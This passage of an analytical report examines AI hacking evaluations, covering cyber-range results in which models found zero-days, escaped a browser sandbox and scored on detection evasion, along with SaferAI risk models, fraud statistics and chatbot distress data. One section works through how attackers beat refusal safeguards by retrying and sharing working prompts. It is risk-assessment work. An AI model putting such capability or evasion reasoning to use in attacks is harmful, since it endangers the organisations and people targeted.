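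Memory may not explain the whole drop of 61 points, because the recent flaws may also have been harder to exploit. Separating these explanations would take two sets of equally difficult flaws, one from before the end of the model's training data and one from after it. Memory clearly doesn't explain all of the models' success. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the recent flaws, and that during the test it found and used two "zero-days", flaws still unknown to the people who maintain the software. It couldn't have learned about those from published accounts.

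The 39% result is the better guide to how the model would do with unfamiliar flaws. The 100% mostly shows that the original benchmark is too easy to measure further progress, and OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as saturating it. But memorised attacks can still do harm. A company that hasn't updated its software for three years is exposed to flaws that attackers have known about for that long, and an attack does the same damage whether the model worked it out or remembered it.

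Memory is a much less likely explanation for the Zero Energy results. AISI built the network itself, and the Astra models succeeded the first time AISI used it. AISI had also planted no route, so no official solution could have leaked.

### Tests on real products

Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, tested GPT-6 Astra on current commercial software and hardware. In its FrontierCyber test, Irregular gives the model a verifiable objective but doesn't plant a flaw or a route for reaching it. Some challenges require finding a new flaw, while others can be solved with a known one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol.

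| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and apart from the elite challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol did worst on the easy ones. Even professional testers are evidently not very good at predicting which challenges will be difficult for a model, which makes the zero in the last row harder to interpret. The elite challenges may be far beyond GPT-6 Astra, or some may be closer to its current ability than their label suggests.

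GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days during the test. One affected a widely used database system, including its latest version at the time, and could have let an attacker with network access to a server run commands on it. Another was in the JavaScript engine of a common browser, but Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, which isolates web content from the rest of the computer. With the sandbox on, an attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past it.

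Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI seems to disagree. In its own expert-led assessment, GPT-6 Astra attacked a hardened browser, escaped its sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an account with few privileges. AISI considers Zero Energy a hardened network.

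Some of the disagreement may be about what "hardened" means. A browser with its sandbox on is hardened compared with one that has it off, but a company can add many more layers of protection, and Irregular doesn't specify how many a "fully hardened" target has. The teams may also have given the model different amounts of time and help. The results can all be true, but they leave much uncertainty about the best-protected systems, such as those that run banks or power grids. This makes it harder to rank harms, because attacks on such systems account for much of the tail risk, the risk of rare, very large losses.

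Another of Irregular's tests measures individual skills. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% in simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. In avoiding detection, it averaged 52%, up from 51%. Attackers need this last skill most when someone is watching the network. AISI's most striking result came from Zero Energy, where nobody was watching, so the model didn't need to avoid detection.

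### Small samples and unequal budgets

Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) compared GPT-5.5's two completed runs on The Last Ones with Mythos Preview's three. With only ten runs, such a small difference could easily be luck, and GPT-5.5 also completed three in AISI's May report.

The newer version of Mythos Preview completed six runs and the earlier version completed three, but the difference could be luck. If the nine successes were distributed at random among the twenty runs, the newer version would get six or more of them about 18% of the time. The newer version also succeeded on Cooling Tower, where the earlier version had failed, which makes a real improvement more likely.

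The Zero Energy results are less open to this doubt. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs. A model with a 78% success rate would do that only about 5% of the time, so Astra's true success rate under those conditions is probably above 78%.

Irregular's results show how much the choice of score can matter. In CyScenarioBench, its test of long attacks in ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios, which is a more accurate measure than the average if an attacker can keep trying rather than getting only one chance.

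Token budgets also differ between models. The AI Security Institute (AISI) let recent models use up to 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones, but stopped two older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, at 10 million. Models kept making progress as they used more tokens, so comparing final scores would exaggerate how much the newer models had improved. Comparing all of them at 10 million tokens is fairer, and AISI's results allow this.

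Testers connect a model to software, often called a scaffold, that lets it run commands and see the results. A better scaffold can also raise the same model's score. AISI uses a simple scaffold for its puzzles. This keeps scores comparable over time but lowers them.

Scores from different testers don't belong in one ranking, because they depend on the tasks and testing conditions as well as the model. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 100% on ExploitBench, 59% on CyScenarioBench and 38% on FrontierCyber.

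### What a failure shows

A success proves that a model can complete a task under the conditions of the test. A failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because it might have succeeded with more tokens, better tools or different instructions. As Thesis9 notes, AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have completed Zero Energy with more time or different prompting. Chance can also hide an ability. A model that succeeds on 20% of attempts has about a 7% chance of failing 12 in a row.

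This is a problem for a developer that cites a failed hacking test as a reason to release a model. For example, AISI reported that a model had failed Cooling Tower, and a newer version of the same model completed it about a month later. A failure is more convincing if the developer gives the model a large budget, good tools and many attempts, and has skilled people investigate why it got stuck. If the model ran out of tokens while still making progress, the failure is hardly reassuring. If it stopped making progress early and stayed stuck through another 50 million tokens, it probably lacks some ability that the task requires.

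Even then, the conclusion applies only to that version of the model. Newer versions and better scaffolds can overturn it, so a developer that relies on a model's failure as evidence of limited capability has to repeat the test.

### Are the tests too easy?

Many people object that the ranges are unrealistic. Real companies have security teams, and a clumsy intruder may set off an alarm and lose access within minutes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, describes another argument that some critics make, which is that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on various cyber benchmarks but its launch didn't lead to a catastrophe.

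The tests measure what a model can do with its safeguards off. Damage also depends on the safeguards, on who wants to attack and on how well the victims defend themselves, so the lack of a catastrophe is a weak argument against the tests. The critics would be right to object to treating a high score as a prediction of disaster, but AISI doesn't do this.

The point about realism is stronger. The usual reply is that testers put in less effort than a determined attacker would. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy over four days in November, and 12 runs at the median price come to about $2,000. A criminal gang hoping for a ransom of several million dollars could spend a hundred times as much. It could also write better tools, have experienced hackers guide the model and keep going for months. AISI's results support this, since the models it tested were still improving when they reached their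 token limits.

Repeated attempts alone would greatly raise a model's chance of success. A model that completes an attack in 30% of its runs has an 83% chance of completing it at least once in five independent runs. Runs on a simulated network are independent because AISI can reset the network each time. On a real network, the first failed attempt might alert the security team, who could then close the route before the second.

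So the reply is only partly convincing. More effort helps an attacker find a way through a network, but it may also make detection more likely. An attacker can get around this by trying many companies, since a company that hasn't heard of the earlier attempts won't be on its guard. This works better for criminals who will take money from anyone than for a government that wants to get into one particular power company.

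A test range without defenders is fairly realistic for a small business or a village school, which may have nobody watching its network, but less so for a large bank, which has people on duty around the clock. The tests are therefore better evidence about attacks on poorly defended organisations than about attacks on the well-defended ones where a single break-in could do the most damage.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the Zero Energy result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models can probably do more than the test required. That is reasonable as a claim about capability under the same conditions, but not as a minimum for success against real companies, where an alert security team could push the success rate well below 100%. AISI announced in May that it would add active defences to its ranges. The next version of Zero Energy will also have separate tests for attacks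 that start outside the network and attacks that start from a foothold inside it.

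## From test scores to expected damage

Estimating damage from a hacking test result requires information the test leaves out, such as how many people would attack with the model's help and how much a successful attack costs.

Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, published a method for estimating expected damage from test scores in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out the general approach, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to hacking. The researchers call each calculation a risk model. It covers one kind of attack and produces a range of yearly losses in dollars, which is needed to rank harms by expected loss.

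### Nine kinds of attack

Murray and colleagues describe an attack by its attacker, target and method. Their lists of each allow 560 combinations, far too many to estimate. For the hacking study, they narrowed these to nine by favouring attacks that have often happened before and dropping those that were unrealistic, nearly the same as another or unlikely to benefit from AI.

In the simplest case, an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000 gets into a company's email and changes the payment details on an invoice. A California couple diverted $2.8 million this way. In the most advanced case, a leading country's best hacking unit steals designs from a company that makes missiles and aircraft.

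Attacks with a track record are easier to estimate, but modelling only those leaves out anything new, such as an AI agent spreading a worm through self-driving cars. Murray and colleagues accept this because they think new kinds of attack are a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. The nine attacks also don't add up to the total risk from hacking, since each is narrowly defined. The ransomware model for small companies, for example, covers only firms with 75 to 250 employees whose attackers get in through a flaw in a public-facing website or device. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn that many current risk models may give only a lower bound. A lower bound can still help in choosing between two defences, but it is poor evidence that a model is safe to release.

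### The four factors

Every one of the nine risk models multiplies four factors:

expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

An attacker here can be a person or a group. AI could raise any of the four factors: the number of attackers, by enabling people who lacked the skill; the number of attempts each one makes, by saving existing groups time; the chance that each attempt works; or the damage from a successful attack, by helping an intruder find the data a company would pay most to keep private.

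The chance of success takes the most work to estimate. Murray and colleagues split it into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hackers' methods into 14 objectives. They assume that an attack fails if any necessary step fails, so they multiply the chances of the steps. These are the chances without AI for ransomware against a small company:

| Step | Chance of success, given that the step before it worked |
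|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% |
| Running malicious code | 50% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% |
| Deploying the ransomware | 80% |

Together they give about 11%. Even then, only about 30% of victims pay.

Because the chances of success at each step multiply, modest help with every step can make the whole attack much more likely to succeed. If AI raised all five chances by ten percentage points, the attack would succeed about 23% of the time, more than twice as often as without that help. A test that measures one skill at a time could easily miss this combined effect.

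Some steps can be completed in more than one way. An intruder might have a stolen password with a 30% chance of working and a software flaw with a 20% chance. If the intruder can try both and the two are independent, the chance of getting in is 44%. If trying one rules out the other, the chance is 30% or 20%, depending on which one the intruder tries.

### A world without AI

The baseline is the yearly loss if attackers had no useful AI. Murray and colleagues took it mostly from crime statistics and case studies of the previous two or three years, and a security expert reviewed each baseline. To test whether reviewers would notice mistakes, they sent one expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three, which is encouraging, although the test covered only one person and three false numbers.

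Incomplete records are a bigger problem. Criminals don't publish their failures, and many victims keep quiet, so there is little data on how often attacks fail. The figures can also change quickly for reasons unrelated to AI, so a baseline from one year can be badly wrong for the next. The average payout to criminals using LockBit, a ransomware service, fell from about $30,000 in 2024 to about $5,000 in 2025, after police disrupted the group.

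### From a benchmark score to a factor

Murray and colleagues then used two benchmarks to connect AI models' test scores to the four factors. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag puzzles, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. For each factor, they chose whichever benchmark seemed more relevant and asked experts questions such as how many attacks each group would attempt in a year if a particular benchmark task were the hardest an AI model could reliably do.

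This works only if the tasks are ordered by difficulty. Cybench's tasks can be ordered by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has no such measure, so the researchers had a language model rank its tasks in several ways and combined the rankings.

But AI models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result the team had came from an OpenAI coding agent that solved five of the 47 tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. The team added up these ranks to get 113, then found the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose ranks added up to no more than that. This was the first 14 tasks, with a total of 105. The experts' estimates therefore apply to a hypothetical model that can solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder, while the real agent failed 12 of those 14 but solved three much harder ones. The team calls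 the procedure imperfect, and it is hard to tell which of the two would be more useful to a criminal.

Neither benchmark tests social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access. The experts had to guess from puzzle scores how well an AI model would write a phishing email or negotiate a ransom, and many found the ransom question hard to answer.

### People and simulated experts

Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each estimated ten factors at five levels of AI capability for a single risk model, the one for ransomware against small companies. For every estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their answers and estimated again.

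Much of the disagreement was about what holds criminals back. Some experts expected AI to bring new groups into ransomware. Others replied that the hardest part of joining the business isn't technical. They noted that LockBit had asked newcomers for a one-bitcoin deposit, and that victims are less likely to pay a group without a reputation. Experts who expected AI to increase the number of attacks pointed out that finding flaws and writing attack code take up most of a group's time. Others wondered whether groups would want to attack much more often, since each attack raises the risk of police attention.

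Each expert needed a lot of time to make fifty estimates, so the team used simulated experts for the rest. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five specialists, such as a malware analyst and an intelligence analyst, and had it answer as each of them for all nine risk models. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible ones.

On the one risk model that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of the damage, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the factors are multiplied. If three factors are each 70% too low, the product is too low by a factor of 37. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was as much as ten or more times higher than the simulated one.

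It isn't clear whether the human experts or the simulated ones were closer. One human expert estimated that a factor with AI would be a third of its baseline value, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of capability. The description of one simulated specialist listed a tendency to estimate attackers' abilities conservatively as a bias, which may have lowered the numbers. Jackson and colleagues also raise the problem of circularity, because an AI model is estimating what AI models can do.

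### The Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a diagram of boxes joined by arrows. Each box stands for something uncertain, such as the number of attackers, and lists its possible values with a probability for each. An arrow from one box to another means that the first affects the second. In these risk models, arrows run from the benchmark scores at the top to the factors and steps they affect, and the yearly loss is at the bottom.

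To use the network, someone enters benchmark scores, such as those of a new AI model. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range and multiplies the values to get one possible yearly loss. It repeats this many times. If 90% of the results are below $500 million, the network gives a 90% chance that the expected yearly loss is below that figure.

The range reflects the experts' uncertainty about the average year. It doesn't show how much worse a bad year could be, or how likely a single $20 billion blackout is. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling tail risk separately, and expect their totals to be too low for attacks in which a few rare cases cause most of the damage.

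They also simplified the connections between boxes. In reality, a higher chance of success would probably attract more criminals, but the network has no arrow for this. Adding the missing arrows is hard because the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of factors. Jackson and colleagues calculate that five factors form ten pairs and ten factors form 45. For each pair, an expert would have to estimate how strongly one factor depends on the other, usually without any data.

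### Results at three levels of capability

Murray and colleagues compared three cases: no useful AI, the best AI of October 2025, and "saturated" AI that can do the hardest tasks they chose from Cybench and BountyBench. For the best AI, they used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 55% of the Cybench tasks it attempted, and the OpenAI agent, which scored 12.5% on BountyBench. Models now finish whole cyber ranges, so the saturated case is probably the better guide to late 2026.

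These are the simulated experts' results for October 2025:

| Attacker | Attack | Yearly loss compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Invoice fraud through a company's email | Higher, with the largest rise |
| One to three criminals | Data theft with stolen passwords, then extortion | Higher |
| One to three criminals | Phishing for passwords to sell | Higher |
| About ten professionals | Flooding a company's systems with traffic | Higher |
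| About ten professionals | Ransomware, small company | Higher |
| About ten professionals | Ransomware, large company | Lower |
| Leading state hackers | Sabotage of a regional power company | Higher |
| Leading state hackers | Sabotage of a large power company | Higher |
| A state's top unit | Theft of weapons designs | Lower |

With saturated AI, the estimated losses were even higher. The factor that contributed most to the increase, out of the four, varied by attack, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. The results also gave little sign that AI would help ransomware groups move from small companies to large ones.

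The two falls deserve suspicion. The simulated experts argued that unreliable AI tools would get in the way of highly skilled attackers, which is plausible. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, and this alone can lower an average. For quantities such as damage, the risk model calculates the average as:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline damage runs from $1 million to $15 million, with $2 million most likely. The average is $4 million. If a simulated expert keeps $2 million as the most likely value but narrows the range to between $1 million and $3 million, the average falls by half, to $2 million.

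Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, but think the results can help with relative questions such as which risks to prioritise. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that two risk models can disagree widely about yearly damage and still agree on which of three countermeasures is best. Such relative judgements work when the same method produced all the numbers. They wouldn't help compare hacking with harmful chatbot conversations, because SaferAI's method has so far been tried only on hacking and its developers don't claim that it works for diffuse harms. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can give a false sense of precision, particularly in comparisons across domains.

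The four factors would fit some consumer harms better than others. Fraud has attackers, attempts, a success rate and a loss per victim, and the invoice attack is already a kind of fraud. A chatbot that worsens some users' depression has no attacker, so an estimate would have to start from the number of vulnerable users and the effect of the conversations on them. That effect is much harder to estimate than a ransom.

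### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Without AI, 100 groups each attempt 10 attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $2 million. That makes 50 successful attacks and a yearly loss of $100 million. With a new AI model, each group attempts 15 attacks and 8% succeed. There are now 120 successful attacks, which cost $240 million, so the marginal risk is $140 million a year.

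More attempts alone would have raised the loss to $150 million, and a higher success rate alone would have raised it to $160 million. Those two increases add up to $110 million. Studying the effects separately and adding them would miss the other $30 million, which arises because the additional attempts also succeed at the higher rate.

In a product, a 10% change in any factor changes the result by 10%, so the factor that matters most is the one people know least about. Here is what happens to the $240 million when one input at a time varies over a plausible range:

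| Input | Range | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 80 to 130 | $192 million to $312 million |
| Attempts per group | 10 to 20 | $160 million to $320 million |
| Chance of success | 4% to 12% | $120 million to $360 million |
| Damage per success | $0.5 million to $8 million | $60 million to $960 million |

Damage affects the result far more than any other input. The ranges are made up, but the pattern matches what Murray and colleagues found with their human experts, who disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. Unlike a probability, which can't exceed 100%, damage has no upper limit.

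The cost of an attack also affects the baseline, so the marginal risk runs from $35 million to $560 million over the same range. The hacking model could therefore rank well below or well above a scam tool that adds $200 million a year. Better hacking tests wouldn't settle which ranks higher, because they provide little information about what a break-in costs.

Rare disasters make the cost especially hard to estimate. If 119 of the 120 attacks cost $1 million and one costs $121 million, the average is still $2 million. An expert who pictured a typical attack would put the average at $1 million, and their estimate of the total would be half the correct figure.

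Defenders can also change the result. If companies used AI to fix flaws faster and brought the success rate back to 5%, the yearly loss would be $150 million and the marginal risk only $50 million. Murray and colleagues left out such responses because they think attackers probably adopt AI faster than defenders do.

### Should only marginal risk count?

In the example, $100 million of the loss would happen anyway. An influential argument for leaving such losses out comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues wrote during a dispute over whether developers should let anyone download their models. They argued that showing a model can help with an attack proves little unless someone compares the model with what attackers already have, such as search engines and older hacking tools, and considers how well existing defences would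 cope. They found that research at the time was too weak to establish how much risk open models added.

The argument is strong when the decision is about one model, because withholding a model can prevent only the harm it would have added. If criminals can already do everything the model would let them do, withholding it deprives legitimate users of its benefits and protects nobody. OpenAI's "net new" criterion for choosing priorities is based on a similar idea.

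A baseline that includes earlier AI creates the moving-baseline problem that Ziosi and colleagues describe. A company that accepts up to $50 million per release could then let through the whole $140 million in four releases of $35 million each.

Competition makes this worse. If two developers release equally capable models in the same week, each can truthfully say that its model adds almost nothing to the risk, because criminals could use the other one. Each claim is right about a single company's choice, but neither counts the total increase in risk from both releases, which a regulator who could have stopped both would want to know.

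SaferAI avoids this by comparing every model with the same no-AI baseline. But that baseline is getting harder to establish. Jackson and colleagues point out that attackers are building AI into their work in ways outsiders can't see, so there may soon be few attacks that clearly involved no AI. Researchers might then have to recruit people to attempt attacks with and without it. They could do this for simple attacks on a simulated network, but not with a state's best hacking unit.

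A sensible compromise is to use different baselines for different decisions. A single release should be compared with what attackers could otherwise use. Deciding how much attention hacking deserves calls for comparison with a fixed point, even if the estimate is rough. Anyone who chooses a baseline for hacking also needs to use it for fraud.

### Before or after safeguards

Murray and colleagues estimate risk before safeguards, assuming that attackers have full access to an AI model's dangerous abilities. They left out a possible fifth factor, the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, because determined attackers can still do so. They cite Anthropic's November 2025 report of a spying campaign in which hackers used its AI to carry out attacks.

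A fifth factor, how often a model refuses harmful requests, could change the order of models. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for prohibited cyber help, so 8.5% got through, compared with 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In an invented example, Astra would add $140 million a year in losses without safeguards and Sol would add $60 million. If the share of requests that got through were also the share of attackers who got full access, Astra would add about $12 million and Sol about $25 million, so Sol would rank as more harmful.

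But attackers can try again. If their attempts were independent, 20 tries at 8.5% each would give an 83% chance of at least one success, and most of Astra's advantage would be gone. Real attempts aren't independent, because some wordings may fail every time, and an attacker who finds one that works can reuse it and share it with others. But one helpful answer is rarely enough for a whole attack, and a developer may close an account after a series of suspicious requests. The 91.5% is good evidence that Astra's safeguards are better than Sol's, but multiplying it by a loss wouldn't give the expected damage.

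Safeguards on one model also do little if attackers can get the same abilities elsewhere, such as from a model they can download and modify. The fifth factor should then be the chance that attackers can get the ability from any source, which one developer's refusal tests can't measure.

There are good arguments for ranking risks after safeguards. The risk that remains is the one people face, and a developer that left its safeguards out of the ranking would have no reason to improve them. Ranking this way also matches the fraud records, which only show losses that happened despite safeguards.

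The main objection to ranking risks by the damage expected with safeguards in place is that a risk can look small because someone is working hard to control it, as industrial water pollution did on EPA's list. A developer that saw only the $12 million figure might cut the team that was keeping it from being $140 million. Safeguards can also fail suddenly, when someone finds a new way around them or steals the model. Ranking the risks both with and without safeguards addresses much of this problem. The difference between the two figures, $128 million in the example, is the damage the safeguards are expected to prevent in a year, and a large difference means that keeping the risk low depends heavily on them.

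### The record in 2026

Numbers can be checked against events, which is one of Murray and colleagues' main reasons for preferring them to words like "significant". If a risk model predicts ten times the damage but yearly losses hardly change, they say, someone should review its estimates. One of their ransomware models can be tested this way. It predicts that once AI can do all the BountyBench tasks, each ransomware group will carry out many more attacks that combine encryption with data theft, enough for security firms to notice.

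The clearest change in 2026 was a rise in the number of known software flaws. The French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that the year's count had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the total for 2025. VulnCheck, a security firm, attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

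If the share really held at 1.4% while the number of reported flaws doubled, attackers used about twice as many flaws as the year before: 1.4% of 50,000 is 700, and 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400. The damage may not have doubled, because one flaw may let criminals into a single company and another into thousands. Many of the new reports also came from people trying to fix software, and a fixed flaw is less useful to an attacker than an unreported one.

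The UK's NCSC was seeing more AI-driven attacks by late November, but officials had not yet seen attacks increase as fast as the number of recorded flaws, let alone as fast as AI models' test scores.

One explanation is delay. Criminals need time to learn new tools and change a business that already makes money. Victims may take months to discover a break-in and longer to work out what it cost. Flaws recorded in October may not be exploited until the following year. The most capable models also have safeguards, so many attackers may have to wait until a less restricted model is as capable.

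The NCSC's forecasts fit this reading. In January 2024 it judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. In May 2025 it extended the outlook to 2027 and expected attacks to become more frequent and intense, but thought fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. That last forecast may prove too cautious, given what AI models have since done on undefended simulated networks.

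The other explanation is that the gap between capability and harm is real and may last. If attackers exploit only 1.4% of known flaws, they probably aren't limited by a shortage of flaws. SaferAI's experts described obstacles that may matter more: finding partners, avoiding the police and getting victims to pay. Better hacking skills help little with any of these. For example, a company with $20 million in revenue can't pay a $50 million ransom, however skilled the attacker is.

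The evidence so far fits both explanations. It is also a weak test of SaferAI's estimates, which assume that every attacker has full access and that defenders don't respond. The losses of 2026 happened with safeguards on and companies fixing flaws at record speed, so losses below the estimates could mean that the experts overestimated AI or that the defences worked. Murray and colleagues add that AI models and attacks are both changing so quickly that it is hard to attribute a rise in attacks to any particular level of capability.

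The two explanations predict different things for 2027. If the harm is only delayed, security firms should see more attacks per group, and attackers should start to exploit a larger share of the flaws recorded in 2026. If the limits are mostly outside the software, test scores will keep rising while the number of paid ransoms stays about the same. Until there is more data, someone who ranks hacking by its expected loss should give a wide range, from close to the losses already recorded to an estimate that assumes attackers get full access.

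## Measuring consumer harm from records and usage data

Consumer harm usually becomes visible only after a model is released, whereas testers can measure a model's hacking ability before anyone uses it in an attack. The evidence of consumer harm comes from complaints and lawsuits, databases of reported incidents, and developers' own data on how people use their products. All three involve real people, but it is hard to tell from any of them how much harm AI caused.

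### Reported fraud

Americans can report online crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records about a million complaints for 2025 and losses of $20.9 billion, up 26% from 2024. Online fraud made up $17.7 billion of the losses.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, keeps its own count. Consumers reported $15.9 billion in fraud losses for 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. The FTC puts the increase over 2024 at about 25%. Adding the two totals could count some losses twice, because the FTC also collects reports from nearly 180 other sources, including government agencies.

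In 2025 the FBI began labelling complaints that involved AI. These are the results for some of the main types of crime:

| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses labelled as AI-related | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Tech support scams | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
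| Romance and confidence scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| Ransomware | $32 million | $0 | 0% |
| All complaints | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or a supplier to redirect a payment. The FBI counts this as fraud, while Murray and colleagues included a version of it among their nine hacking attacks. A comparison of hacking and fraud could therefore count these losses, $3 billion a year, as either one. The direct victims are mostly businesses rather than consumers.

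### What the AI label means

The AI label depends on what victims write. The FBI describes the 22,364 labelled complaints as "reporting AI-related information", and PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes them as schemes "referencing AI". A grandfather who sends bail money after hearing a cloned voice may think he spoke to a real person doing an impression. If so, his complaint wouldn't mention AI, and his loss wouldn't be counted in the $893 million in labelled losses.

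The FBI argues that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved, and cites the gap between the $632 million in AI-related investment losses and the total of more than $8 billion. The conclusion is plausible, but the gap doesn't support it, because the gap would be the same if the other scammers had used no AI.

The label can also include too much. Someone who lost money to a fake "AI trading robot" would probably mention AI in the complaint, even if the scammer had used no AI.

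Complaints with the label involve much larger losses, about $39,900 on average compared with $20,700 for all complaints. Most of the difference comes from the mix of scams, so it does not show that AI makes scams twice as profitable. Investment scams, which involve large losses with or without AI, account for 71% of the labelled losses. Among investment scams alone, the average is $145,000 with the label and $118,000 overall. Among all other complaints, it is about $14,500 with the label and $13,100 overall. Part of the remaining difference may arise because people who lose more write more detailed complaints.

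Because the label is new, there is no earlier figure for comparison. The total rose by 26% in 2025, but nobody can tell from these records how much of the increase came from AI.

### Losses nobody reports

An FTC official told Congress that reported losses are only a fraction of the real ones, because many victims never report them. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, tries to correct for this in *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). It estimates that the true losses for 2025 were $148.2 billion, about seven times the FBI's total, and puts losses from AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion.

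That is also about seven times the FBI's figure, so the federation seems to have used the same multiplier for everything. This makes the AI losses larger but leaves their share of the total at 4.3%. The multiplier corrects for victims who don't report a scam, but not for those who report one without knowing that AI was involved. The federation also writes that AI fraud "added another $6.3 billion", but the FBI uses AI as a label on complaints it has already counted, so the $6.3 billion should be part of the $148.2 billion.

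The two corrections together leave a very wide range. If victims mention AI in only a quarter of the AI-related losses they report, the $893 million would represent $3.6 billion in reported losses, or about $25 billion with the sevenfold multiplier. If instead every victim of a scam that actually used AI mentioned it, and half of the labelled losses came from scams that only used AI as bait, the same multiplier would give about $3 billion.

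The multiplier is also uncertain. A person who loses $100,000 has much more reason to contact the FBI than one who loses $50. If only one in seven victims reports the loss but the biggest losers usually do, multiplying the reported dollars by seven greatly overestimates total losses.

Changes in reporting can also look like changes in crime. The FBI received 2,856 phishing complaints from people aged 60 and over in 2023 and 48,064 in 2025, about seventeen times as many. The amount of phishing older Americans received probably didn't increase that much. More of them may have reported it, or the complaints may previously have gone into a different category.

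### Hacking in the same records

Ransomware accounts for $32 million of the losses in the FBI's table, less than 0.2% of the total. Someone who ranked harms by these records alone would put ransomware far below romance scams.

The figure understates the damage. The FBI warns that it normally leaves out lost business, wages, files and equipment, as well as the cost of hiring a firm to clean up. Some victims report no loss amount, and others go directly to an FBI field office, whose reports IC3 doesn't count. A hospital that paid no ransom but canceled a month of operations might appear in the table with a loss of zero.

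The records understate the harm from both hacking and fraud, but for different reasons, so no single multiplier would make the two figures comparable. Much of the missing ransomware damage is in categories that the FBI doesn't ask about, while most of the missing fraud losses fell on people who never filed a complaint.

### Children in records of money

Children have little money to lose, so dollar totals are a particularly poor measure of harm to them. One example is sextortion, in which a criminal threatens to publish sexual images of the victim unless the victim pays or sends more images. In 2025, people under 20 sent the FBI almost twice as many sextortion reports as people aged 60 and over (11,316 compared with 6,121), but their losses were less than a tenth as large ($1.3 million compared with $14.9 million).

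The same thing happens among complaints with the AI label. The FBI applied it to 214 complaints about crimes against children, with total losses of $9,866, or about $46 each. A ranking by dollar losses would place all 214 together below one ordinary investment scam. The number of complaints is also a poor guide, because shame keeps many sextortion victims from reporting the crime.

### Signs of distress in ChatGPT conversations

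For harmful chatbot conversations, there is no equivalent of the FBI's complaint form. The main public figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October. The company estimated what share of users showed certain signs of distress in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, and 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million:

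| Sign in the conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one sign, so adding the rows counts them more than once. The total number of people is between 1.2 million, if the signs overlap as much as possible, and about 3 million, if they don't overlap at all.

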